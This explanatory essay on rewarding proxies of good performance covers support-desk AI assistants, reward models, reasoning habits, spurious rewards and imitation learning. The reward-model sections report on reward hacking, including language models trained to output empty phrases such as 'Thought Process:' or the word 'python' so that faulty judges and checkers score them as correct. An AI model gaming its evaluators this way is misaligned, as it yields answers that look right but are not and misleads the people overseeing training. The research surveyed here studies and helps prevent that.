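Several results suggest that novices were learning something useful rather than just hurrying. When outages stopped the assistant's suggestions, agents who had used it were still more productive than before they had it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. The benefits were largest for fairly rare problems, where an agent has little experience but the assistant has enough examples to draw on. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. Customers became more polite and asked for a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit.

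### Why did the assistant succeed where targets failed?

The assistant's replies contained some of the experts' product knowledge, whereas a target for short calls or more accounts leaves staff to work out how to meet it.

Agents could also ignore or edit suggestions they thought were bad, whereas a Wells Fargo banker who thought a customer needed no more products still had to meet the day's quota. This freedom was only a partial safeguard, because the top agents increasingly followed the advice even though it made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if the best agents stop producing original solutions, future versions of the assistant will have fewer to learn from.

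Finally, the researchers measured solved problems as well as speed, so they could tell that chats had become shorter without leaving more problems unsolved, and that quality had fallen slightly among the best agents. The study can't show which of these differences mattered most, because the firm never required agents to follow the assistant's suggestions or paid them for sounding like the top performers.

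A newer field experiment shows why it matters which outcomes a company measures. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) examines an AI assistant for customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The assistant helped agents identify problems faster, shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but it disrupted the work of top agents. It also didn't reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, which suggests that it hadn't improved the solutions. A manager who saw only chat times and ratings would have thought customers were getting better answers, when they may just have been getting the same answers sooner and more pleasantly.

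## Does rewarding the marks of good answers make language models better?

Each round of training makes a language model more likely to give highly scored answers and less likely to give poorly scored ones, whereas support agents could ignore the assistant's suggestions.

### How developers score answers

For tasks without an answer key, such as giving advice or writing essays, developers usually train a reward model to score answers, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual formula, people prefer an answer that scores a to one that scores b with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. Some developers use an existing language model as the judge instead.

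In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often do the scoring. It compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the code against tests, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

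If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### How a judge comes to reward style

A reward model learns from people's choices, not from quality itself. Suppose people prefer complete answers, which tend to be longer, so the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons. A reward model that had learned only about length would score the longer answer 0.85 points higher. Completeness causes both the length and the preference, but a language model trained with this reward model could gain the same 0.85 points by repeating itself. Headings and bullet points could be rewarded in the same way if careful writers use more of them, and so could agreement if people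 tend to prefer answers that share their opinions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists length bias among the causes of reward hacking.

Researchers can measure how much a judge depends on style by rewording an answer without changing its content. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes such a test on a judge that scores individual steps of reasoning. After a model had trained against this judge, researchers rephrased the model's answers and 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from phrasing.

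Some language models used as judges reward style even when an answer has no content. Zhao and colleagues gave judges non-answers such as a single colon or a phrase that often opens a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B marked 80.6% of these as correct, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. When a model trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs became "Thought Process:". Good solutions often begin with such a phrase, so the judge had probably learned a real correlation.

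A model exploits a bias only if it happens to produce the rewarded feature often enough for training to reinforce it. In another experiment in the review, researchers planted eight biases in judges. The models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

Retraining the judge partly helps. Li and colleagues trained a judge to reject the empty phrases that had fooled it, which cut its average number of wrong approvals during a training run from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time. To keep a judge from favoring longer answers, a developer could train it only on pairs of similar length, so that it has to use other differences. The judge might then overlook a real benefit of length, because a thorough answer sometimes needs more words.

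Simple checking programs tend to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rejecting correct answers mostly slows learning, but accepting wrong ones can be much worse if the model can learn to produce them reliably.

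### Four habits of models that improve

Many models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for habits in this working that help a model learn. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

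Qwen had shown four habits more often from the start:

- *Verification*: checking a result.
- *Backtracking*: giving up an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting*: splitting the problem into steps.
- *Backward chaining*: working back from the target.

Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so this comparison alone provides little evidence about the effect of the habits. Gandhi and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write 1,000 solutions that showed chosen habits. They trained Llama to imitate these solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved greatly when the examples included backtracking, and it matched or beat Qwen when they included all four habits.

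The researchers also tested whether Llama had improved simply because it wrote more or saw correct solutions. When they trained it on examples whose working was either empty or filled with placeholder symbols to the length of real working, its final score was 30% to 35%, about the same as without any examples. When they used only examples that showed the habits but reached the wrong answer, Llama did as well as it had with correct ones. They also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text rich in the four habits, and it again caught up with Qwen. Similar text with few of the habits helped little.

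This is good evidence that the habits helped Llama learn Countdown. It is weaker evidence for rewarding them, because the reward was 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format, with nothing for the habits. Reinforcement learning could therefore keep the useful habits and discard the rest. When Llama began with all four, it learned to backtrack and verify more but used the other two less. A fixed reward for all four would have kept encouraging those two as well.

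Qwen also changed how it worked through puzzles. Early on, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another without commenting. A reward that counted written checks would have discouraged this change, even though Qwen was solving more puzzles by then.

Countdown suits these habits unusually well, because a player can try a combination, see immediately that it misses the target, and try another. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to matter in coding or creative writing. Both main models were also small, even by 2025 standards.

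### Is longer reasoning better?

Earlier researchers improved models' scores by adding the word "wait" when a model was about to stop, which made it continue and often recheck its work. This might suggest rewarding models for reasoning longer or for reviewing their work. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) examined both length and review in ten reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

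Hard questions lead to both long working and wrong answers. To control for difficulty, Feng and colleagues had each model answer every question 16 times and compared only answers to the same question. They used 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and 198 hard science questions. For most models, shorter answers were more often correct, and so were those that spent a smaller share of their text on review. Claude 3.7 was an exception in mathematics, where its answers with more review did better. The pattern was mixed on easier mathematics problems.

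The researchers then had Claude 3.7 turn each piece of working into a diagram of steps and mark the abandoned ones. The share of abandoned steps predicted wrong answers more reliably than length or review did, for all ten models and in both subjects. When the researchers generated 64 answers to each problem and kept the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics contest rose by roughly 5% to 13% compared with a random choice.

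This selection test doesn't show what would happen if a model abandoned fewer steps, although Feng and colleagues call it causal evidence. A trait that merely accompanies success works well for picking from existing answers, just as it does for choosing between two existing support agents. In a better test, the researchers took 240 pieces of working that had led to wrong answers, deleted an abandoned branch from each and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often it then reached the right answer.

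| Model | Abandoned branch | Left in | Deleted | Replaced by a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 | First | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Last | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

A failed attempt therefore seems to affect what the model does next, even after the model abandons it. The measured effect may be too large, because the sample contained only working that ended in a wrong answer, and abandoned attempts may do less harm in working that ends in a right one.

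These results are compatible with the benefits of backtracking in Countdown. Llama rarely backtracked, so it had a lot to gain, whereas the ten reasoning models already reviewed their work often. Reviewing may follow the same pattern as questions at the support desk, where the first few help and later ones do harm. The two studies also measured different things. Gandhi and colleagues looked at how much a model improved in training, while Feng and colleagues looked at which of a model's answers were right.

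The share of abandoned steps would still be a bad reward. A model could get a perfect score by never abandoning a step, even when its approach was clearly failing. It could also leave its failed attempts out of the written working.

Results from programming also count against a general reward for length. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) gave six reasoning models 100 coding tasks and then asked for more or fewer steps. Extra steps sometimes fixed a failed task, but the effect depended on the model and didn't grow steadily with the number of steps. Cutting 10% to 30% of the steps often did no harm on standard tasks but significantly reduced success on hard ones. When people examined the reasoning, the most common fault they found was omission, especially of unusual cases that the code needed to handle, and a reward for length would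 credit more text about an obvious case as much as text covering a missing one.

### Rewards with no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a rise in accuracy after training doesn't show that the reward was a good one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, with five different rewards.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
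| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in a box, as the instructions asked | 13.8 |

The random reward did better than the reward for boxed answers, even though it didn't reward any trait. A developer who tested only the reward for boxed answers might have concluded that boxing answers improves reasoning.

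The gains depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and only the reward for correct answers gave significant gains on both OLMo2 models. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data cutoff, the reward for correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

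Shao and colleagues' reward for wrong answers often rewarded reasoning that was mostly correct. They took the wrong answers from the model's own most common responses, and many were close to the right answer. Some may even have been right. Gupta and Joshi report that when other researchers collected a model's supposedly wrong answers in this way, 16.4% turned out to be correct. That research, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), found that training on such labels left the model less accurate than training on correct ones. The average training reward was still 149% higher with the wrong labels, because the model was already inclined to give those answers.

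### Rewarding Python

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It also wrote out the code's output itself, often correctly. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with the random reward raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%, and accuracy also rose.

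The researchers tested whether the code was helping by forcing models to begin their answers with "Let's solve this using Python." The table compares the effect of this forced opening with the correlation in ordinary answers.

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Change when forced to use it, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
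| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

The correlation matched the direction of the change in all four models' scores, but not its size. Forcing Qwen2.5-7B to use Python every time lowered its score by 19 points, but the drop would have been less than 2 points if its Python answers had kept their usual accuracy. The forced opening may have had other effects, since even meaningless filler text in the instructions can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. Llama models, which had not used Python at all, lost more than 20 points when forced to use it.

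Shao and colleagues then rewarded the trait directly, giving a point to any answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The two mathematics models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, while other models improved little. The reward worked for models that already used code well, so a designer who copied it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to another model would probably have seen little improvement.

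The reverse experiment supports the same explanation. When answers earned a reward only if they were boxed and contained no Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had got worse when rewarded for boxing alone, gained 8.9 points, presumably because its Python had been lowering its scores. But Python doesn't explain all of the gains, since rewarding correct answers still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Python was banned.

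A similar reward failed badly in experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi describe. The researchers trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a checker that accepted correct answers but also anything containing "python". The model ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. With a checker that accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", it reached 64.3%. When the fault occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because the word no longer gave enough of an advantage.

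The size of GRPO's group-based advantage may explain part of the difference. Once every answer in a group contains "python", all the advantages are zero and training stops changing the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started with answers that used code to solve the problem, reached that point within about 20 steps. If the rewarded word had appeared mostly in bad answers, training would have spread those answers just as quickly.

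### Why did random rewards help?

Researchers still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. In the version of their paper revised in February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a limit in GRPO on how far one update should raise the probability of a word. With a typical limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. They argue that, even with random rewards, clipping favours what the model already tends to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python. When they switched clipping off, the steady gains disappeared, although performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

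Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. Clipping could lower the score in their runs, and switching it off often raised it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than that of the ordinary updates. They think random rewards help models that are already strong because random mistakes in the reward do less damage to them. In support, they trained a stronger version of Llama with random rewards and clipping, and it improved, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Without clipping, the same Llama's score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then dropped sharply as training became unstable. They conclude that clipping keeps training stable but doesn't teach the model anything.

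Their formula for the damage only partly supports this. If n of G answers are right, the expected damage is n(G − n)/G. With 16 answers, it is 4 when half are right and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are right. The explanation therefore has to rely on which kinds of mistake occur as well as the total damage.

The gains may also have come from memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems on LiveMathBench, a newer test, so its training data had almost certainly included MATH-500. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and only correct rewards gave steady gains on them.

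Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for this memory inside the model. They found a group of layers that seemed to trigger recall of stored answers after training with spurious rewards. They could raise or lower the model's score on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular connections in those layers. Llama and OLMo2 did not show this pattern.

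Part of the gain may not reflect better mathematical ability. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower when they put questions in its official chat format, so training could raise its score just by teaching it to handle that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its instructions, which are easy to add.

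Memory can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared two versions of OLMo2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more carefully chosen material. When both learned from the same answers, written by the later version, with the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference had to come from the models. Mao and colleagues think the later version had abilities that it wasn't yet using reliably.

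Their most striking results should be read with caution because they come from the best of many runs. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but it gained an average of only 4.5 points over 16 runs. Someone who saw only the best run would greatly overrate random rewards, and a developer would need correct answers to identify that run.

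The question was still open in October 2026, according to Gupta and Joshi. The explanations can all be true of the same model, which may have memorised some answers, struggled with the format and made too little use of a good method. Under each explanation, training can bring out what a model already has, whatever the reward. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so some rewards may have good published results because of Qwen. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing any new reward on several families of models and comparing it with a random reward.

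### Rewarding confidence and consistency

Models tend to be right more often when they are confident or give the same answer repeatedly. Some developers therefore reward these traits when they have no answer key. One such reward, for giving the most common answer, added 27.1 points in the experiments by Shao and colleagues.

Rewarding answers that match the most common one can work even if the most common answer is usually wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the most common answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers differ from each other, so most didn't match the most common answer and correctly received no reward.

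In one large comparison, every reward of this kind failed with longer training, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the model's score on the reward kept rising. In a separate study, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. A reward for consistency can rise while accuracy falls because a model can always become more consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time.

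Confidence has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues found that models could improve whether their answers became more or less predictable. When trained on a harder set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became more certain without becoming more accurate.

A little outside checking can prevent much of this. One study rewarded the most common answer only if it also passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Across nine tests, one model averaged 35.40 with this method, compared with 35.56 when trained on the correct answers.

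## Would copying successful performers directly work better?

A designer who doesn't trust any list of traits could train the learner to copy the performers' actions. In *behaviour cloning*, the simplest kind of imitation learning, the designer records the situations the performers faced and the action they took in each, then trains a policy to predict the action from the situation. At the support desk, the records would be the top five agents' calls, and the policy would predict what the agent says next.

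The usual penalty for each recorded step is −log p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the performer took. The penalty is 0.11 if the policy gave that action a 90% chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1% chance.

Copying successful performers directly means nobody has to choose traits or weights. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to hold a wet cup, which a person can show a robot much more easily than describe in a formula. Copying also removes the reason to push a trait to an extreme. If the top agents ask two or three questions per call, a policy that asks ten or hangs up predicts their behavior badly.

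### How small mistakes add up

The policy learns from situations the performers encountered, but once it acts, its own actions affect what it faces next. Suppose a copy of a top agent misreads a customer's answer and suggests the wrong fix, leaving the customer confused and annoyed. The top agents' calls contain few customers in that state, so the copy has few examples to learn from and is more likely to make another mistake.

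In a hypothetical worst case, a copy has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, and after its first error it gets every later step wrong. On average, it gets about 0.2 steps wrong in a 20-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, so a task ten times as long has about 90 times as many errors.

The general bound comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate as:

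cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, each step has a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the copy's error rate in situations the expert encounters. There are two factors of T because a longer task has more chances for a first error and more later steps that an error can spoil.

Ross and colleagues saw this in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, the copy kept falling off. Training it on more laps by the human expert didn't help, because the laps were nearly identical and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The copy often got stuck against obstacles because its training examples didn't include what to do right next to one.

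Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), is to ask the expert about the situations the learner encounters. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done at each point, and the designer adds these answers to the data and retrains. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track. At the support desk, a novice would take the calls and a top agent would review the recordings, noting what she would have said.

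With this method, the extra cost grows roughly with u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small, but if a single mistake can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time, and it may be unsafe in tasks such as driving, where the learner's mistakes can be dangerous.

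### When errors grow more slowly or much faster

The loss from copying grows with the square of the task's length in the worst case, but some learners avoid this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a task, instead of its error rate per step. The paper assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one policy throughout, the loss grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the total reward is fixed, such as one point for a solved problem, length makes no difference.

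Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game fit this, since longer tasks were no harder to copy. But they think the instability people see in practice is probably real, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain it.

Copying is harder for robots because their actions are continuous, so a robot can't turn a joint by exactly the same angle as an expert, the way a language model can choose the same word. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. An error that grows by 10% a step is about 190 million times as large after 200 steps. In one simulation, which they designed to be hard, sending the system no commands eventually worked better than any of the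 learned policies.

The proof covers simple policies that choose one action at a time and respond smoothly to the current situation. More complex policies can do better, including those that use *action chunking*, which means committing to several actions at once. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, in the worst case no method can avoid exponential growth in error using the expert's demonstrations alone.

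### Copying the wrong cause

A designer who copies performers doesn't need to know what causes success, but the policy still has to learn what causes the performers' actions, and it can get this wrong. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings, but one of them can't see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the recordings well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. The other learns to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only after braking.

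The researchers reproduced the problem in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong. One learner saw the ordinary view, and another also saw the previous action, which in Pong appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The learner with more information needed many more demonstrations to match the other one, or never did. In Pong, it was better at predicting the expert's actions in new recordings but scored lower when it played.

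Experts often repeat an action for many steps in a row. If an expert changes action once every 20 steps, the rule "do the same again" predicts 95% of the actions correctly, but a learner that follows it never changes action.

Real driving policies seem to have this problem when they can see the car's recent path. De Haan and colleagues reproduce these figures from a study by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game:

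| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures vary a lot between runs, but the policy that predicted less well did better on all three driving measures. A low prediction error on recordings therefore isn't enough to show that a copy will work, and someone has to test it by letting it act.

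De Haan and colleagues' solution is to use intervention to find out which inputs matter. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then run it with different subsets and see which ones score best. Pong had 30 inputs after compression, which gives about a billion subsets, but the method doesn't have to try every subset because it estimates a separate weight for each input. On two simple control tasks, the method closed most of the gap within tens of trial runs. It also removed the handicap in two of the three Atari games and reduced it in the third.

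This version needs the score from each run as well as demonstrations, so a designer who can't measure results couldn't use it. A second version asks the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. It helped on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert imperfectly predicts the score.

Models that learn to drive by copying recorded drivers also tend to stay still once they have stopped, for instance at a traffic light. In the recordings, a stopped car usually remains stopped the next moment. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) used a statistical test to choose the inputs that helped predict the car's future speed, and kept only 2 of 128. In simulation, this cut failures from staying still by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30%. The test identifies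 true causes only if the data include everything that influences the speed, which is a strong assumption on a real road.

### Robots that learn from the background

Newer robot systems still have this weakness. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six irrelevant cubes lay on the table in every demonstration. The robot succeeded 89% of the time with those cubes present, but only 23% after the researchers took them away, although removing them should have made the task easier.

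The researchers then used a version of de Haan and colleagues' method to choose which image features the robot should use, and success without the extra cubes rose to 82%. Varying the demonstrations worked at least as well when the number of extra cubes ranged from one to six, with each number equally likely. This raised success to 91%. When there were always six extra cubes and only their positions and colours changed, success was 34%. A designer who varies the demonstrations therefore has to guess what will change later.

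Teachers can also point out what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), they attach markers to the relevant objects and name them aloud during the demonstration. In one simulated task, a robot had to pick up a block after training on demonstrations that only showed the block on the left or right of the table. When the block was in the middle, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always succeeded, while robots trained by other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of the advantage may come from extra training scenes in which the system learned the block's position without a demonstration. CIVIL also did better than two alternatives in four tasks with a real robot arm.

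This brings back some of the work that copying was supposed to avoid, because someone again has to decide which features matter. If a teacher marks the wrong object, though, the robot is only badly informed. It doesn't gain a reason to exploit the mistake, as agents do when a manager rewards the wrong trait.

### When the expert knows something the learner doesn't

The brake light is information the learner has and should ignore. Sometimes the expert instead acts on information the learner lacks. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driver who brakes after hearing honking. The learner has only cameras, so it sees the driver brake for no visible reason.

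Suppose the top support agents can see a customer's device status on a second screen, which the recordings don't include. Half of the customers who report a certain fault need a restart, and the other half need a replacement. The agents check the screen and always suggest the right fix. A model trained to copy the agents from the conversations alone learns to suggest each fix half the time, so it is right only half the time.

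The copy could do much better by asking one question about the device, but the top agents never ask it because they already know the answer. More recordings wouldn't help, because they wouldn't show the best behaviour for someone without the second screen. Having a top agent review the copy's calls wouldn't help either if she still had that screen, since she would just name the right fix. Pfrommer and colleagues mention methods that determine when imitation is possible despite hidden information, but these require the designer to supply the causal graph.

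### Copying only the runs that succeeded

Designers who have no expert to copy can collect many attempts by an ordinary performer or program and copy the best ones. Because they choose the attempts by outcome, they can mistake luck for skill.

Suppose a safe act always pays 1, while a gamble pays 10 with a probability of 0.05 and otherwise costs 1. The gamble's average is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 are safe and 500 are gambles, of which 25 win. The result of copying depends on which attempts the designer keeps:

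| Attempts copied | Share that gambled | Average result of the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 0.28 |
| Those that scored at least 1 | 4.8% | 0.93 |
| Those that scored 10 | 100% | −0.45 |

Moderate selection helps because it removes the losing gambles. Selecting only the very best attempts is worse than not selecting at all, since every attempt that scored 10 was a gamble.

Some programs make this mistake without discarding any attempts. A *return-conditioned policy*, such as the well-known *Decision Transformer*, learns to predict the action from the situation and the *return*, the total reward that the attempt went on to earn. The designer then specifies a high return, and the policy does what usually came before one. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such policies can fail however much data they have. In the example above, a policy given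 a target return of 10 will always gamble.

Their solution is to replace each attempt's return with the average return of its group. The program groups attempts by what the agent did, and is designed to keep the groups from carrying any information about luck. In the example, each gamble would get −0.45, including the 25 that won, and each safe act would get 1. A designer who asked for 1 would then get the safe act.

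The researchers tested this on a similar gambling task and on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The best possible average was 1 in both. The ordinary return-conditioned policy averaged −0.02 on the gambling task and 0.57 on 2048, while the new method averaged 1.0 and 0.81. Training the ordinary policy on 20 times as much 2048 data didn't improve it. The new method needs data that includes the failures, because the winning gambles alone would average 10.

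This problem disappears if the same actions always lead to the same result, because repeating what worked will work again. Many standard tests for these programs are like this or nearly so, and Paster and colleagues think this hid the weakness. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that labelling attempts with their outcomes and imitating them doesn't necessarily improve a policy, although a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

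Developers of language models face this problem when they keep only the attempts that reached a correct answer. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions by sound reasoning and guesses the rest from four options. About 15 guesses will be right, so about 27% of the attempts they keep will be guesses.

Failed attempts can also contain good examples, like the wrong Countdown solutions that taught Llama useful habits. Reinforcement learning uses failures differently, by making them less likely. If a program learned from all 1,000 attempts in the gambling example, the 25 wins would push it towards gambling, but the 475 losses would push it away more strongly.

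### Can a copy beat the original?

The goal of imitation is to match the demonstrator, who may not be very good. Foster and colleagues measure success by how close the copy comes to the expert and don't assume the expert's policy is the best. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) similarly distinguishes how well a learner imitates its teacher from how well it solves the problem.

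A copy can still do better than its demonstrators if their mistakes are inconsistent. Suppose a task has ten steps and each demonstrator has an independent 70% chance of making the right choice at each step. Only about 3% of them will complete the task without an error. A copy that reproduces their behaviour in the same proportions will do no better. But the most common choice at each step is the right one, so a copy that always makes that choice will make no errors. This doesn't help if most demonstrators make the same mistake, as they might if they all had the same training.

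Selecting better demonstrations can also raise the level a learner can reach, as long as luck plays a small enough part in the results. To do much better than the demonstrators, a learner usually needs to try things they didn't do and find out how well those work, as AlphaStar did when it moved from imitating human games to playing to win.

Imitation is often the first stage of this kind of training because it makes success common enough to learn from. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. A copy that gets each choice right 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on those. This later stage can also correct faults in the copy, such as getting stuck against obstacles, because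 the learner now practises in the situations its own actions lead to. But it needs a reward, and once the learner is better than its demonstrators, their actions no longer show how it can improve.

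## Would inferring what the performers were trying to achieve work better?

With an accurate model of what its demonstrators wanted, a learner could look for better ways to get it, including ways none of them had tried. A list of traits records only what the demonstrators do. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make their behaviour a good choice, given the effects of each action.

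The actions that performers avoid are also evidence of what they are trying to achieve. The top five support agents could cut their calls to thirty seconds by hanging up, but they never do, so short calls can't be their main aim.

### Feature matching

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts with the example of driving. Most drivers can drive well, but few could write down how much weight they give to following distance, speed and lane. The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, which can be measured just as traits can. The manager's bonus was also a weighted sum, but here the designer doesn't choose the weights.

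The algorithm works as follows:

1. Measure the expert's average total for each feature, usually with later steps counting slightly less.
2. Pick any policy and measure its averages.
3. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. The squares of the weights can add up to at most 1.
4. Stop if the margin is below a chosen tolerance, ε.
5. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, measure its averages and go back to step 3.

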